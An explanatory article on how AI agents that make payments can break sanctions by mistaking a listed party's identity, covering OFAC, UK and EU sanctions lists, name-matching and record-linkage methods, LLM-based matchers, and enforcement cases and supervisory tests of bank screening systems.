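# How mistaken identity can lead AI agents to break sanctions and other legal prohibitions

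## What sanctions forbid and where an AI agent can mistake a party

Sanctions are legal restrictions that governments and international bodies place on foreign states, companies and individuals, usually to change their conduct or to cut them off from money and goods. Many sanctions work through a sanctions list, a published list of parties that people and companies under a government's jurisdiction may not deal with. To comply, they need to know who the other party is. Companies have long used software for most of these identity checks and had staff review the doubtful cases. Some now let AI agents make purchases and payments. These agents are language models that act through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. If an agent mistakes the other party's identity, its owner can break the law without anyone intending it.

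In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer in Ohio gives a purchasing agent access to its invoices, a sanctions search tool and a bank account, and tells it to pay $18,400 to a supplier, Karsova Bearings Ltd. The agent searches for that name, but the tool looks only for exact matches and finds nothing. The agent records "no match" and sends the money. But the supplier is on the US sanctions list, where officials transliterated its name as Qarsova Bearing Company, so the manufacturer has paid a party that US law forbids it to pay.

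### What the lists forbid, and to whom

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the list in this case. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List), contains thousands of names and name variants, along with ships and aircraft. OFAC's sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone in the United States, and every company incorporated there, including its foreign branches. Some programmes also bind foreign firms that Americans own or control. Because the rules apply to individuals and entities, and an AI agent is neither, the Ohio manufacturer remains responsible for complying, whatever work it delegates to an agent.

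In the UK, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office publishes the list, and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of HM Treasury, implements the financial restrictions. According to OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance*, these restrictions apply to everyone in UK territory and to UK nationals and companies anywhere in the world. The EU has more than 40 sanctions regimes. The European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)* explains that the Council of the EU adopts them, that they bind EU nationals and anyone located or doing business in the EU, and that member states investigate and punish breaches. At the United Nations, Security Council committees decide which names appear on a single Consolidated List, and member states must carry out the measures attached to each name, according to the Security Council's *Composition of the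 List*.

Several of these lists can govern one payment. If the Ohio manufacturer has a London branch and a French employee there approves an invoice, US, UK and EU rules all apply to the payment.

"Dealing with" a listed party covers more than paying it. OFSI's definition of dealing with frozen funds includes moving or altering them, or accessing them in a way that changes their amount, location, ownership or destination. UK law separately forbids making funds available to a listed party, directly or indirectly, and the ban extends to goods and other assets the party would probably exchange for money. The European Commission describes a similar ban on providing funds or assets to listed companies, directly or indirectly.

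Sanctions can also impose a duty to freeze property, which US law calls blocking. A US company that comes to hold an SDN's money must put it in a separate interest-bearing account and, as OFAC explains, report the freeze within ten business days. The listed party keeps title to the money, but nobody may transfer or withdraw it without authorisation. A refund can therefore be unlawful, even though it looks cautious. If a listed company has paid the Ohio manufacturer a deposit on some pumps, an agent that recognises the name, cancels the order and refunds the deposit has transferred blocked property.

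Some of OFAC's other lists bar only particular dealings, such as trading a company's securities or opening certain accounts for a foreign bank, so an agent needs to know which list a party is on as well as whether it is on one. OFAC can also license transactions that the rules would otherwise prohibit.

### Agents that buy and pay

A language model on its own produces text. Developers make an agent of it by adding a program that treats some of that text as commands. Such a command is a tool call: the model writes the name of a tool and the values to give it, the program runs the tool, and the result returns to the model as material for its next step. The Ohio agent made two calls that mattered, roughly these:

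```
search_sanctions_list(name="Karsova Bearings Ltd")
send_payment(account="...4471", amount=18400)
```

The search used a name and the payment used an account number, but nothing in either call shows that both belong to the same party.

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, describe warehouse systems that detect a delivery, retrieve the billing information and start the payment. In April, they judged adoption to be at an early stage, with people usually still reviewing and finalising purchases. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that on 17 September 2026 Mastercard released a virtual card that lets ordinary cardholders skip that review, so an agent can buy online without checking in before each purchase. Cardholders can also cap the spending, restrict the retailers or require their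 approval for each purchase.

*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to reach binding deals with suppliers, in volumes that human teams could not handle. Software also pays other software, often for data or computing time. Visa counts 109.6 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025, with an adjusted total value of about $15.0 million. The average payment is roughly 14 cents, so having a person check each one would cost far more than the payment itself.

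Consumers are warier. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers that Sataua cites, 7 percent said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. None of these figures shows how many agents pay business suppliers unsupervised, which matters most for sanctions. They do show that agents can already pay without a person approving each purchase, and that large companies let AI commit them to contracts.

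Banks and card networks have noticed mainly the problem of identifying the payer. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports on an effort by Ant International, Mastercard and Visa to let payment systems recognise trusted agents. An executive at a sister company of Ant International said the questions were who the agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. Because all three concern the payer, the Ohio agent could have answered them correctly and still paid Karsova.

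### Five steps from a name to a payment

The comparison the Ohio agent attempted is called screening, which means checking a customer or counterparty against sanctions lists before or during a transaction. Screening is one use of entity resolution, the general task of deciding whether two records or mentions refer to the same real person, company or object. Five steps lie between the invoice and the payment, and each uses the output of the previous one.

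1. A name or record comes in. It may arrive on an invoice, in an email or from a web page, and it may be misspelled, abbreviated or transliterated by an unfamiliar scheme. Often it is just thin. The UK list can give a person's aliases, date of birth, nationality and passport details, but these help only if the incoming record has something to set beside them. The agent can also damage the record itself. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that a language model can give different outputs for identical prompts, so an agent might read the same invoice as "Karsova Bearings Ltd" on one day and shorten it to "Karsova" on another.

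2. The system retrieves candidates. Comparing every incoming name closely with every listed name takes time, so a first filter may select the few records worth a closer look. Computer scientists call this filter blocking; since sanctions lawyers use "blocked" for frozen property, candidate selection is the safer name. If the true record fails to make the shortlist, no later comparison will find it, and this is what happened in Ohio. The filter may also be searching the wrong list. On 28 January 2026 the UK moved to a single list and stopped updating OFSI's older one, which remains online for reference, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*. A tool that still reads the old file will miss parties that the UK has listed since.

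3. The system decides whether a candidate matches. OFSI separates a name match, where the names agree, from a target match, where the party really is the one on the list. A 15-year-old born in Britain who shares a name with a listed Syrian general is a name match and nothing more. But a close name with a similar date of birth and a different address is a potential target match, because the listed person may be using a new alias, and OFSI wants to hear of it immediately. Company names can be harder still. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, built test pairs from OFAC's lists in which "Havin Bank Ltd" counts as the listed Havin Bank Limited and "Haven Banking Co." counts as somebody else. An agent can go wrong here by picking the wrong answer, and also by picking any answer when the evidence leaves the matter open.

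4. The system traces ownership. The name on an invoice may belong to a company that no list mentions and that a listed party owns. Sanctions can still apply to it: under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, for instance, an entity is itself blocked if blocked parties own 50 percent or more of it in total. The search is therefore for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register. An agent may skip this step, or stop at the first parent company. Had Karsova been an unlisted firm that a listed businessman held through two other companies, a perfect name search would have found nothing, and the payment would have been just as unlawful.

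5. The agent acts. It pays, ships, refuses or freezes. Here an earlier mistake becomes a legal event, and new mistakes can enter too. The agent may treat "no result" as "cleared". It may identify the party correctly and then do the wrong thing, as with the refunded deposit, or send money to an account whose holder it never checked. A JPMorgan private banker whom Gordon interviewed observed that a wrong answer to a question is embarrassing, whereas a wrong agentic workflow has effects on a vastly larger scale. If the Ohio agent saves Karsova as an approved supplier, every later invoice repeats the breach.

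Davidovic and Tourpe propose keeping a model's uncertain judgements separate from the payment itself, which fixed, reproducible rules would authorise and settle. These rules would also enforce sanctions lists. The separation would stop an agent from reasoning its way around a confirmed match. It helps less with the earlier steps, because a fixed rule checks whatever name it is given. If it searches only for exact matches to "Karsova", it will return the same wrong answer every time.

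### Two directions of error

Screening produces a missed match, or false negative, when it treats a listed party as unlisted, and a false match, or false positive, when it treats an unlisted party as listed. According to Allen and Hatfield, missed matches may bring a bank penalties, while false matches slow transactions, use up staff time on manual reviews and annoy customers.

A company that withholds payment from an innocent supplier because of a false match may be in breach of contract, although some sanctions laws protect firms that freeze assets in good faith. The supplier suffers even if the law protects the firm. OFAC advises that someone whose funds a bank has frozen through mistaken identity must apply for a licence to release them.

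The more serious danger arises when an agent checks a party against a list of those it is allowed to deal with. Suppose the Ohio manufacturer has approved a supplier called Karsova, and an invoice arrives from a different, sanctioned company of the same name. An agent that confuses the two will pay the sanctioned company, because it has wrongly matched that company to the supplier file and failed to match it to the sanctions list. Loose name matching is therefore safer when a list names forbidden parties but more dangerous when it names permitted ones, and a purchasing agent may well use both kinds of list in one task.

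Other laws also depend on identifying the party correctly. Export control lists name parties to whom exporters may not send certain goods or technology without a licence, so an agent that mistakes a listed customer for an unlisted company with the same name can ship unlawfully. Governments bar some companies from public contracts (debarment), and an AI agent that buys for a government agency can breach the ban if it fails to recognise a barred company bidding under another name. Computer access laws forbid entering a system without permission, so an agent authorised to test one company's network may break them if it connects to the network of a company with a similar name. Many of these rules do not require intent. OFAC, for example, can impose civil penalties under strict liability, even on a company that had no reason to know it was dealing with a listed party.

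## How software decides whether two records describe the same party

The search tool in the Ohio case checked only whether two names were identical. Most screening software cleans up the text, selects candidate records, compares them field by field and decides which ones match. When several records seem to describe one party, a further step called clustering combines them into a single profile.

Statisticians developed much of this sequence to link birth, marriage and census records. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first computerised version to Newcombe and colleagues, who in 1959 described linking 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The files shared no identity number, so the program combined details such as surnames, initials, birthplaces and sometimes ages, none of which was fully reliable. It found about 98.3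 percent of the true matches, and only about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. Sanctions screening applies the same ideas but is harder, because a payment record may hold little beyond a name and the listed party may be trying to avoid a match.

### Cleaning the text

A record often arrives as a single line of text. Software has to split it into fields, such as name, street and city, before it can compare each field with the same field in another record. It then normalises the text by removing differences that are irrelevant to identity. Allen and Hatfield converted everything to lower case, removed punctuation and expanded common abbreviations, so that "Ltd" became "limited" and "Rd" became "road".

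Even these simple rules can introduce errors. "St" may mean "street" or "saint", so a rule that always expands it to "street" turns St. Mary's Lane into Street Mary's Lane. Abbreviation tables also help little with names transliterated from another alphabet, since several spellings may be equally correct. Allen and Hatfield warn that normalisation is less reliable for names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists.

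### Choosing which records to compare

Comparing every record with every other quickly becomes unmanageable. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) gives the example of two files with 100,000 records each, which produce ten billion pairs. A single payment needs far fewer comparisons, but the time they take depends on the method. In Allen and Hatfield's timings, string-matching software compared 400 pairs in about seven milliseconds, while large language models took almost half a second per pair. At those speeds, checking one supplier against 10,000 listed names would take less than a fifth of a second with string matching and about 75 minutes with a language model.

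Candidate selection avoids most of this work by comparing only records that have something in common. Newcombe's team used Soundex, a phonetic code that keeps the first letter of a name and turns the consonants after it into three digits. Similar-sounding consonants share a digit, so "Ayad" and "Ayot" both become A300, and the program compared them.

Suppose a sanctions list names Sergei Yurchenko, and he sends an invoice as Serhiy Iurchenko, using the Ukrainian form of his first name and a different transliteration of his surname. Soundex codes "Yurchenko" as Y625 and "Iurchenko" as I625, so a filter that requires equal surname codes never pairs the two records. It does pair the listed man with an unrelated Sergei Yurchenkov, whose surname is also coded Y625. The same filter would miss the Ohio supplier, since "Karsova" is K621 and "Qarsova" is Q621.

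Neither the matcher nor a human reviewer can recover a pair that candidate selection leaves out, because both receive only the shortlist. Fellegi and Sunter called such pairs implicit non-links. They showed that candidate selection raises the rate of missed matches by the combined probability of the true matches it excludes that a full comparison would have linked or sent for review. If candidate selection keeps 95 percent of the true matches and the matcher recognises 99 percent of those it receives, the system's recall, the share of all true matches that it finds, is about 94 percent, and a perfect matcher would raise it only to 95 percent.

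Designers therefore try to keep the filter loose. OpenSanctions, which merges sanctions lists and other public records into one database, searches in two stages. According to its *Tuning the matching algorithm*, an index first gathers a broad set of candidates, and a slower algorithm then scores them. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that the organisation uses to find duplicate records by looking for shared name fragments and shared passport, tax and phone numbers. This index would probably pair "Yurchenko" with "Iurchenko", because the two names have eight letters in a row in common.

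The analysts who labelled the pairs in that dataset saw only pairs the index had produced, so accuracy figures based on it cannot measure how many true matches the index missed. The search service can also drop candidates, because by default it returns at most five results. If a name is common enough, the right record could rank sixth and be left out.

### Measuring how alike two names are

The simplest measure of similarity is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Software can convert it to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1.

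Turning "Sergei Yurchenko" into "Serhiy Iurchenko" takes four substitutions: g to h, e to i, i to y, and Y to I. Both names have 16 characters, counting the space, so their similarity is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Turning "Sergei Yurchenko" into "Sergei Yurchenkov" takes one insertion, and the longer name has 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/17, or 0.94.

Screening software then applies a matching threshold, the score at or above which it reports a match. Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, a guide to one commercial product, says that most customers set the threshold at 80 percent. With edit distance and a threshold of 0.80, the software misses the listed man and reports the stranger. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would catch the listed man, but the stranger scores higher on this measure, so any threshold that catches the listed man also reports the stranger.

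Jaro-Winkler similarity is more forgiving. It counts the characters that two strings share in roughly the same position, subtracts something for shared characters that appear in a different order, and adds a bonus if the strings begin alike. The Jaro part is

```
J = (c/length1 + c/length2 + (c - t)/c) / 3
```

where c is the number of shared characters and t is half the number of them that are out of order. In lower case, "sergei yurchenko" and "serhiy iurchenko" share 14 characters, with one swap, which gives 0.893. Winkler's bonus for the shared opening "ser" lifts this to about 0.93. The listed man now clears the threshold, but Yurchenkov scores 0.99.

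Binette and Steorts say that Jaro-Winkler works well on strings of fewer than nine characters, which is a reason to compare names word by word. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes a free service that combined Jaro-Winkler with Soundex and compared both whole names and their parts. OFAC added another algorithm in 2021, and *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) advised users to repeat any tests they had run on the old version. Only the tool's name field tolerates near matches, so a misspelled address can still cause it to miss a match. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a match threshold and leaves the choice to each user's risk assessment.

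Company names add another difficulty because the legal form may make up much of the string. With "Ltd" expanded, "karsova bearings limited" and "qarsova bearing company" differ by eight edits over 24 characters, a similarity of 0.67. Without the legal forms, they differ by two edits over 16 characters, and the similarity rises to 0.88. With the same measure and threshold, the software would therefore catch the Ohio supplier if normalisation removed the legal forms and miss it if not. The software can only remove legal forms it recognises, and OpenSanctions warns that its company matching is particularly vulnerable to misspellings such as "Lymited".

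The meaning of a match score depends on the algorithm that produced it, and a score of 0.94 does not mean a 94 percent chance that the parties are the same. OpenSanctions recommends a threshold of 0.7 for its standard algorithm and suggests 0.5 for another whose scores run lower. An agent that receives only the score has no way of knowing that its meaning depends on the algorithm.

### From similarity to probability

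String measures also ignore how many other people would match equally well. Two records that share the name "John Smith" are much weaker evidence of a match than two that share a surname found in only one family. The statisticians Fellegi and Sunter developed a model, still widely used, that accounts for this difference.

The model uses two probabilities for each field. The m probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same party. It is below 1 because records contain errors and people change their names and addresses. The u probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different parties. If the field agrees, its weight is log2(m/u). If it disagrees, its weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A missing field has a weight of zero. The software sums the weights, and because the logarithms are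 in base 2, each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

If the total is above an upper threshold, the system links the records. If it is below a lower threshold, the system declares a non-link. Fellegi and Sunter called anything in between a possible link, which a person reviews. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for review. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes choosing the thresholds in practice as a subjective process that relies on manual review of record pairs or on trying several values and measuring the results.

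To turn the weights into a probability, one also needs a prior, the chance of a match before anyone looks at the fields. The calculation is then

```
odds of a match = prior odds
                  x m/u for each field that agrees
                  x (1 - m)/(1 - u) for each field that disagrees
```

Suppose the chance that a given counterparty is the listed person is 1 in 100,000, and that two records of the same person agree on the name 90 percent of the time (m = 0.9). If the name is common and 1 in 2,000 other people share it (u = 0.0005), m/u is 1,800. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives odds of 0.018, or a probability of about 1.8 percent. If the name is rare and only 1 in 10 million other people share it, m/u is 9 million and the probability is about 99 percent. A string measure would give both exact matches a perfect score.

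The company can also compare birth dates. Suppose two records of the same person agree on the date 80 percent of the time, and records of two different people agree 1 time in 22,000, since 60 years contain roughly 22,000 days. Matching dates then multiply the odds that the records describe the same person by 17,600, and differing dates divide those odds by 5. The last column below assumes that the company links two records when the probability of a match is above 99.5 percent and dismisses the match when it is below 0.5 percent.

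| Evidence | Total weight | Probability of a match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common name agrees | 10.8 | 1.8% | Review |
| Common name and birth date agree | 24.9 | 99.7% | Link |
| Common name agrees, birth date differs | 8.5 | 0.4% | Non-link |
| Rare name agrees | 23.1 | 99% | Review |
| Rare name agrees, birth date differs | 20.8 | 95% | Review |

In the last row, a different birth date barely weakens the match on a rare name, because m is set on the assumption that the dates differ in one true pair in five. With cleaner records, m would be higher and the same disagreement would count much more against a match.

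Some commercial screening products are built on similar reasoning. In ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works*, an exact match on "Muhammad Ali" scores 34. A matching country raises the score to 67 and a matching birth year to 95. An exact match on "Concetta Fierravanti-Wells" scores 98 on the name alone.

These results depend on the inputs. A freight company that serves a heavily sanctioned region might face a prior of 1 in 1,000, and a match on the common name alone would then give a probability of 64 percent. The u probability is fairly easy to estimate from name frequencies, but m is harder. Fellegi and Sunter's method assumes that clerks misreport every name equally often, which is doubtful for a list full of transliterated names. A listed party may also respell its name deliberately. An m based on ordinary typing mistakes will be too high for such a party, so the software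 will overstate how strongly a difference in spelling indicates a different party.

OFAC's guidance for pairs that go to review, updated in September 2026, recommends comparing everything in the listing with everything known about the counterparty and, if necessary, asking for more information, such as corporate registration documents. An identical address may not be enough, since many businesses can share one. In the model's terms, the reviewer adds fields until the total leaves the middle band. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) points out that a name might be all the evidence a screener has, so this may be hard to do.

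### When the fields are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are conditionally independent. Among records of different people, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely, and the same must hold among records of the same person. Ten fields that can each agree or disagree produce 1,024 possible patterns, and without this assumption a model would need an m and a u for every pattern. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) notes that analysts typically cannot estimate that full model, so they commonly assume independence.

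Names and countries can easily violate the assumption that fields are independent. Suppose that 1 in 50 of a company's counterparties come from the listed person's country, so that u for the country field is 1/50. With m at 0.9, a matching country multiplies the odds by 45 and raises the probability that a record with the common name belongs to the listed person from 1.8 percent to about 45 percent. But if the name is common mainly in that country, perhaps half of the other people who bear it live there. The correct multiplier is then 1.8, and the probability is about 3 percent. The software's figure is too high because it counts much of the same evidence twice. It would make a similar mistake if it treated a Soundex match and a high Jaro-Winkler score on the same surname as two separate fields.

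Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would still work when fields were not independent, as long as the files held enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues that largely supports this view. Modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields discriminated poorly between people and made little difference when they discriminated well. In sanctions screening, a name and a country on an invoice discriminate poorly between parties, so ignoring the dependence is likely to make matching less accurate.

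### Joining pairs into profiles

The model also compares each pair of records separately, so its results can conflict. If record A matches B and B matches C, then A and C must describe the same party, but the model may classify them as different parties when it compares them directly. Clustering resolves such conflicts by grouping records. A data provider can do this when it combines several governments' lists, long before an agent runs a search.

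A record with few details can lead software to merge the records of two different people. An entry that reads only "S. Yurchenko, Kyiv" might match both Sergei Yurchenko, born in 1971, and Stepan Yurchenko, born in 1984. If the software merges all three records and keeps both birth dates, each man will match a profile that is partly about the other. If it keeps only one date, a search for the other man may fail.

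A wrong merge can also spread to connected records. About a third of the 755,540 pairs that Smith and colleagues released came from automatic merges of records, including those of political offices and ownership, made after analysts matched the people or organisations behind them. If the analysts had matched the wrong people, the connected records could also have ended up in the wrong profile.

### Matchers that learn, read and search

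Later methods change how the system weighs the evidence and, most recently, where the evidence comes from. A learned matcher sets its weights using pairs of records that people have labelled as matches or non-matches. OpenSanctions used one in production, a logistic regression that combines 18 features, including name similarity, dates and identity numbers. Because it fits the weights together, it can give less weight to features that overlap, which the basic Fellegi-Sunter model cannot do. Its errors come from the labels and from the features its designers chose. Smith and colleagues describe two men on a Pakistani list who share the name Khalid Mehmood but have different national identity numbers and fathers. The matcher scored the pair at 0.98, close to its maximum.

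Large language models can compare two records as text, without training on labelled pairs. They can draw on information that string measures lack, such as common abbreviations for types of company, and they have outscored older software in published tests. Because they are slow, Allen and Hatfield propose using them only for doubtful cases. Their system accepts exact matches and pairs that score above 98 out of 100 on a string measure, rejects pairs below 45, and sends the rest to a model. This cut running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy. Judged by edit distance, both Yurchenkos would go to the model. It might well identify Serhiy as the Ukrainian form of Sergei, but equivalent names cannot establish that the man behind the invoice is the one on the list.

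Models introduce errors of their own. Smith and colleagues found that models missed genuine matches across different alphabets and gave too much weight to trivial discrepancies, such as dates one day apart. The researchers' standard prompt also told models to look for contradictions and to declare a match if they found none. This suits a dataset in which 77 percent of the pairs are true matches. But two records that share only a common name contain no contradiction, so a model screening payments with the same prompt would link them, even though the probability that they describe the same party is 1.8 percent by the calculation above.

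The middle outcome has also tended to disappear. Smith and colleagues' output format allowed only "positive" or "negative". Allen and Hatfield asked for a score from 0 to 100, but the models' scores clustered near 0 and 100. Those scores were reasonable in their test, because the models only had to decide whether two strings were versions of the same name, and the strings contained enough information to do so. The strings in a real payment often do not show whether two parties are the same, and a system that never returns a middling score will never send such a case to a person.

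*Agentic ER* (Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that an agent should look for the missing evidence. The agent plans its next step, then runs a comparison, searches an outside source or asks a person. It uses the result to update its assessment of whether the records match, and repeats this loop until the decision is stable. Given "Karsova Bearings Ltd", such an agent might look up the company's registration number, find an earlier name in the registry and search the sanctions list again under that name. The new search matters most, because a pair that candidate selection has dropped can't be recovered within the same search, but a new search using another spelling may find the true record.

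In the paper, Papadakis and colleagues propose an architecture and a research agenda, not a tested system, and they list many ways in which it could fail. The agent may stop too early and settle on a wrong match, or retrieve so much irrelevant material that it obscures the evidence. It may use up its budget before it finishes and have to decide anyway. Errors in early steps compound in later ones, and the researchers say that these are difficult to track.

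In sanctions work, their formula for the agent's goal (expected accuracy minus penalties for cost and delay) could favour an agent that never reports a match. When only 1 counterparty in 100,000 is listed, such an agent is 99.999 percent accurate and incurs little penalty for cost or delay. The goal would have to penalise a missed match far more heavily than an unnecessary search.

The pages an agent finds by searching may also not be independent evidence. Suppose the agent finds a web page that gives the counterparty the same employer as the listed man, and that such a page is 20 times as likely to exist if they are the same person than if they are different people. For the common name, this raises the probability of a match from 1.8 to about 26 percent. If the agent then finds two more pages that copied the claim from the first and counts each as new evidence, it will calculate a probability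 of more than 99 percent.

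## Why and how often screening misses a listed party

On 6 February 2023, a person on the UK sanctions list used a UK passport to open a current account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. According to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, the name on the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter in the forename compared with the list, one changed letter in the surname, and no middle name. The changed letters were common alternatives for writing Russian names in English. The bank's sanctions screening raised no alert, and by 24 February the bank had processed 24 payments to or from the account, worth £77,383.39.

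OFSI did not publish the name, but an invented one with the same pattern shows how poorly two versions of a name can match in screening software. Suppose the list has Alexei Ivanovich Raitsin and the passport has Aleksei Raytsin. By edit distance, which counts single-character changes, the names are 13 edits apart over 24 characters, a similarity of only 0.46. The missing middle name accounts for 10 of those edits. If the software ignores a middle name that one record lacks, three edits remain over 15 characters and the similarity rises to 0.80. That just reaches the 80 percent threshold that most users of the Thomson Reuters product choose, but a bank with an 85 percent threshold would still miss the customer.

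Another check at the same bank did recognise the name. Banks also screen for politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public position makes them a higher risk for corruption. Bank of Scotland's parent, Lloyds Banking Group, used a commercial list for its PEP screening. The name on the passport matched an entry on that list, which produced an alert on 7 February, the day after the account opened. But Lloyds did not use a commercial list for its sanctions screening, so that check missed the customer even though Lloyds already held the matching spelling.

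Staff began reviewing the PEP alert on 20 February. A search of news coverage showed that the customer was under sanctions, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The bank had not explicitly told staff to pass every possible sanctions connection to a sanctions team, and the account stayed open for four more days, until an investigation of a related account exposed the mistake. The software's error had let the customer open the account, but £75,000 of the £76,000 that the customer received arrived in the four days after the reviewer's error. An AI agent reading the same news coverage could also misjudge whether the sanctions still applied.

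OFSI imposed a £160,000 penalty, half of what the bank would have paid if Lloyds had not reported the breach voluntarily. OFSI noted that firms have no explicit duty to buy commercial lists, but it expects firms with greater exposure to sanctions either to buy one or to supplement the official list with information they already have.

An earlier American case involved a difference in punctuation. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) describes how Apple kept paying SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian app developer, after the US listed it as a narcotics trafficker in February 2015. Apple screened its developers on the day of the listing, but it later explained that its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list.

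The letters "d.o.o." stand for a limited liability company in Slovenia. If software counts capitals and full stops as differences, the two strings are six edits apart over ten characters, which gives a similarity of 0.40. Converting both to lower case and deleting the full stops makes them identical. Removing the legal form as well would leave only "sis", which is so short that it could match many innocent companies, and the software would need other evidence to tell them apart.

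Apple had that evidence. The address in its records matched the one on the list. It also had the full name of the company's majority owner, whom OFAC had listed on the same day as the company. But Apple had recorded him as an "account administrator" and screened only people recorded as developers. It made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps, and identified SIS as a listed company in February 2017, after improving its screening tool. Apple settled for $466,912 and reconfigured the tool to handle variations in spelling and capitalization and each country's company suffixes.

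### Titles, long names and faulty lists

Misspelling is only one reason screening fails. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, has assessed more than 150 of them since February 2022 and tested some of their screening software. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes several kinds of listed name that the software missed for other reasons.

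Honorifics caused some misses by lowering match scores so far that no alert appeared. If the list has "General Alexei Raitsin" and the payment has "Alexei Raitsin", the title's eight extra characters, including the space, reduce the edit-distance similarity to 0.64. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, although many people in Indonesia and Afghanistan have only one name. Others excluded names containing digits. Some long names exceeded a character limit, so the software didn't process them and raised no alert.

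The data can also be wrong before any comparison begins. The FCA found errors and omissions in vendors' lists, late updates, and customer records with placeholders instead of real dates of birth. At one wholesale bank, the filter recognised ship names only in certain formats or with a prefix, so it missed simpler versions of the names of ships linked to a listed person, and the bank processed the payments.

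Firms often do not know that their software has such gaps. Several firms in the FCA's tests had to ask their vendor why a name had produced no alert. In tests of 31 banks and payment institutions, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), found that some did not know how similar two names had to be for their system to report a match, or that the vendor could change this threshold for them (DNB, 2023).

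An AI agent that calls such software as a tool is in a worse position than the firm's staff, who can phone the vendor. If the tool returns an empty list both when a name is not on the sanctions list and when the name is too long to process, the agent cannot tell which happened. A well-designed tool would return an error when the name is too long.

### What supervisors found when they tested banks

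Supervisors can measure missed matches directly by testing banks' systems with names known to be listed. AML Analytics, which sells these tests to regulators, describes the method in *The regulatory case for repeat Thematic Reviews*. The company builds a test file from the official lists. It copies some names exactly and uses more than 70 algorithms to alter others, imitating misspellings and other variations. It also adds names that are on no list, to measure false matches. Each bank runs the file through its own system, and the tester counts how many listed names produce an alert.

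The fullest published results come from Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial supervisor. For its *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (2024), it gave 19 banks 5,000 names from the UN and EU lists. It tested customer screening, which checks the people and companies that hold accounts, separately from transaction screening, which checks the parties to each payment. It also published averages from similar tests at 75 institutions in other countries. AML Analytics reports two sets of results for another European regulator, which it does not name.

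| Systems tested | Exact names missed | Altered names missed |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish banks, customer screening, 2024 | 13.7% | 36.1% |
| Swedish banks, transaction screening, 2024 | 3.9% | 11.6% |
| 75 institutions elsewhere, customer screening, 2024 | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| 75 institutions elsewhere, transaction screening, 2024 | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| Unnamed European country, 2022 | 19% | 36% |
| Unnamed European country, 2025 | 10% | 10% |

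Results varied widely between the Swedish banks. The median customer screening system missed only 0.7 percent of exact names, so a few very poor systems account for most of the 13.7 percent average. Many more systems had trouble with altered names. The median system missed 26.6 percent of them, the best 3.9 percent and the worst 95 percent. Larger banks generally did better.

Four of the weakest banks used the same software and objected that the test was unfair. Their system could screen a name only after the bank had registered it as a customer, and the test file did not separate first names from surnames. These banks found 27.8 percent of the altered names on average. If each bank counts as one of the 21 customer screening systems tested, leaving them out lowers the average miss rate from 36 to about 28 percent. Finansinspektionen considers it a risk in itself if a bank's customer records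 are structured differently from the official lists.

The Swedish customer systems missed 1.6 percent of companies and 17.1 percent of people when the spelling was exact, but about 36 percent of both when it was altered. This matters for purchasing agents because most of their counterparties are companies, and a supplier's name may reach them through an invoice, an email or a scanned document.

Screening can miss a listed party even when it has an exact identifier to check. Finansinspektionen tested whether transaction screening reacted to the bank identifier codes of seven sanctioned banks. These codes are unique and appear on the sanctions lists, so software that is set to compare them needs no similarity measure. On average, the systems detected 5.1 of the seven codes, and three systems detected none.

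A bank can usually catch more altered names by lowering its matching threshold, but its staff then have more alerts to read. One Swedish system generated almost 50 alerts for every altered name it found. Some banks, however, both missed many names and raised many false alerts. The bank that missed the most names in transaction screening failed to catch 42 percent of those spelled exactly, and it also had an unusually high share of false alerts. Such a bank could presumably reduce both kinds of error by improving its settings.

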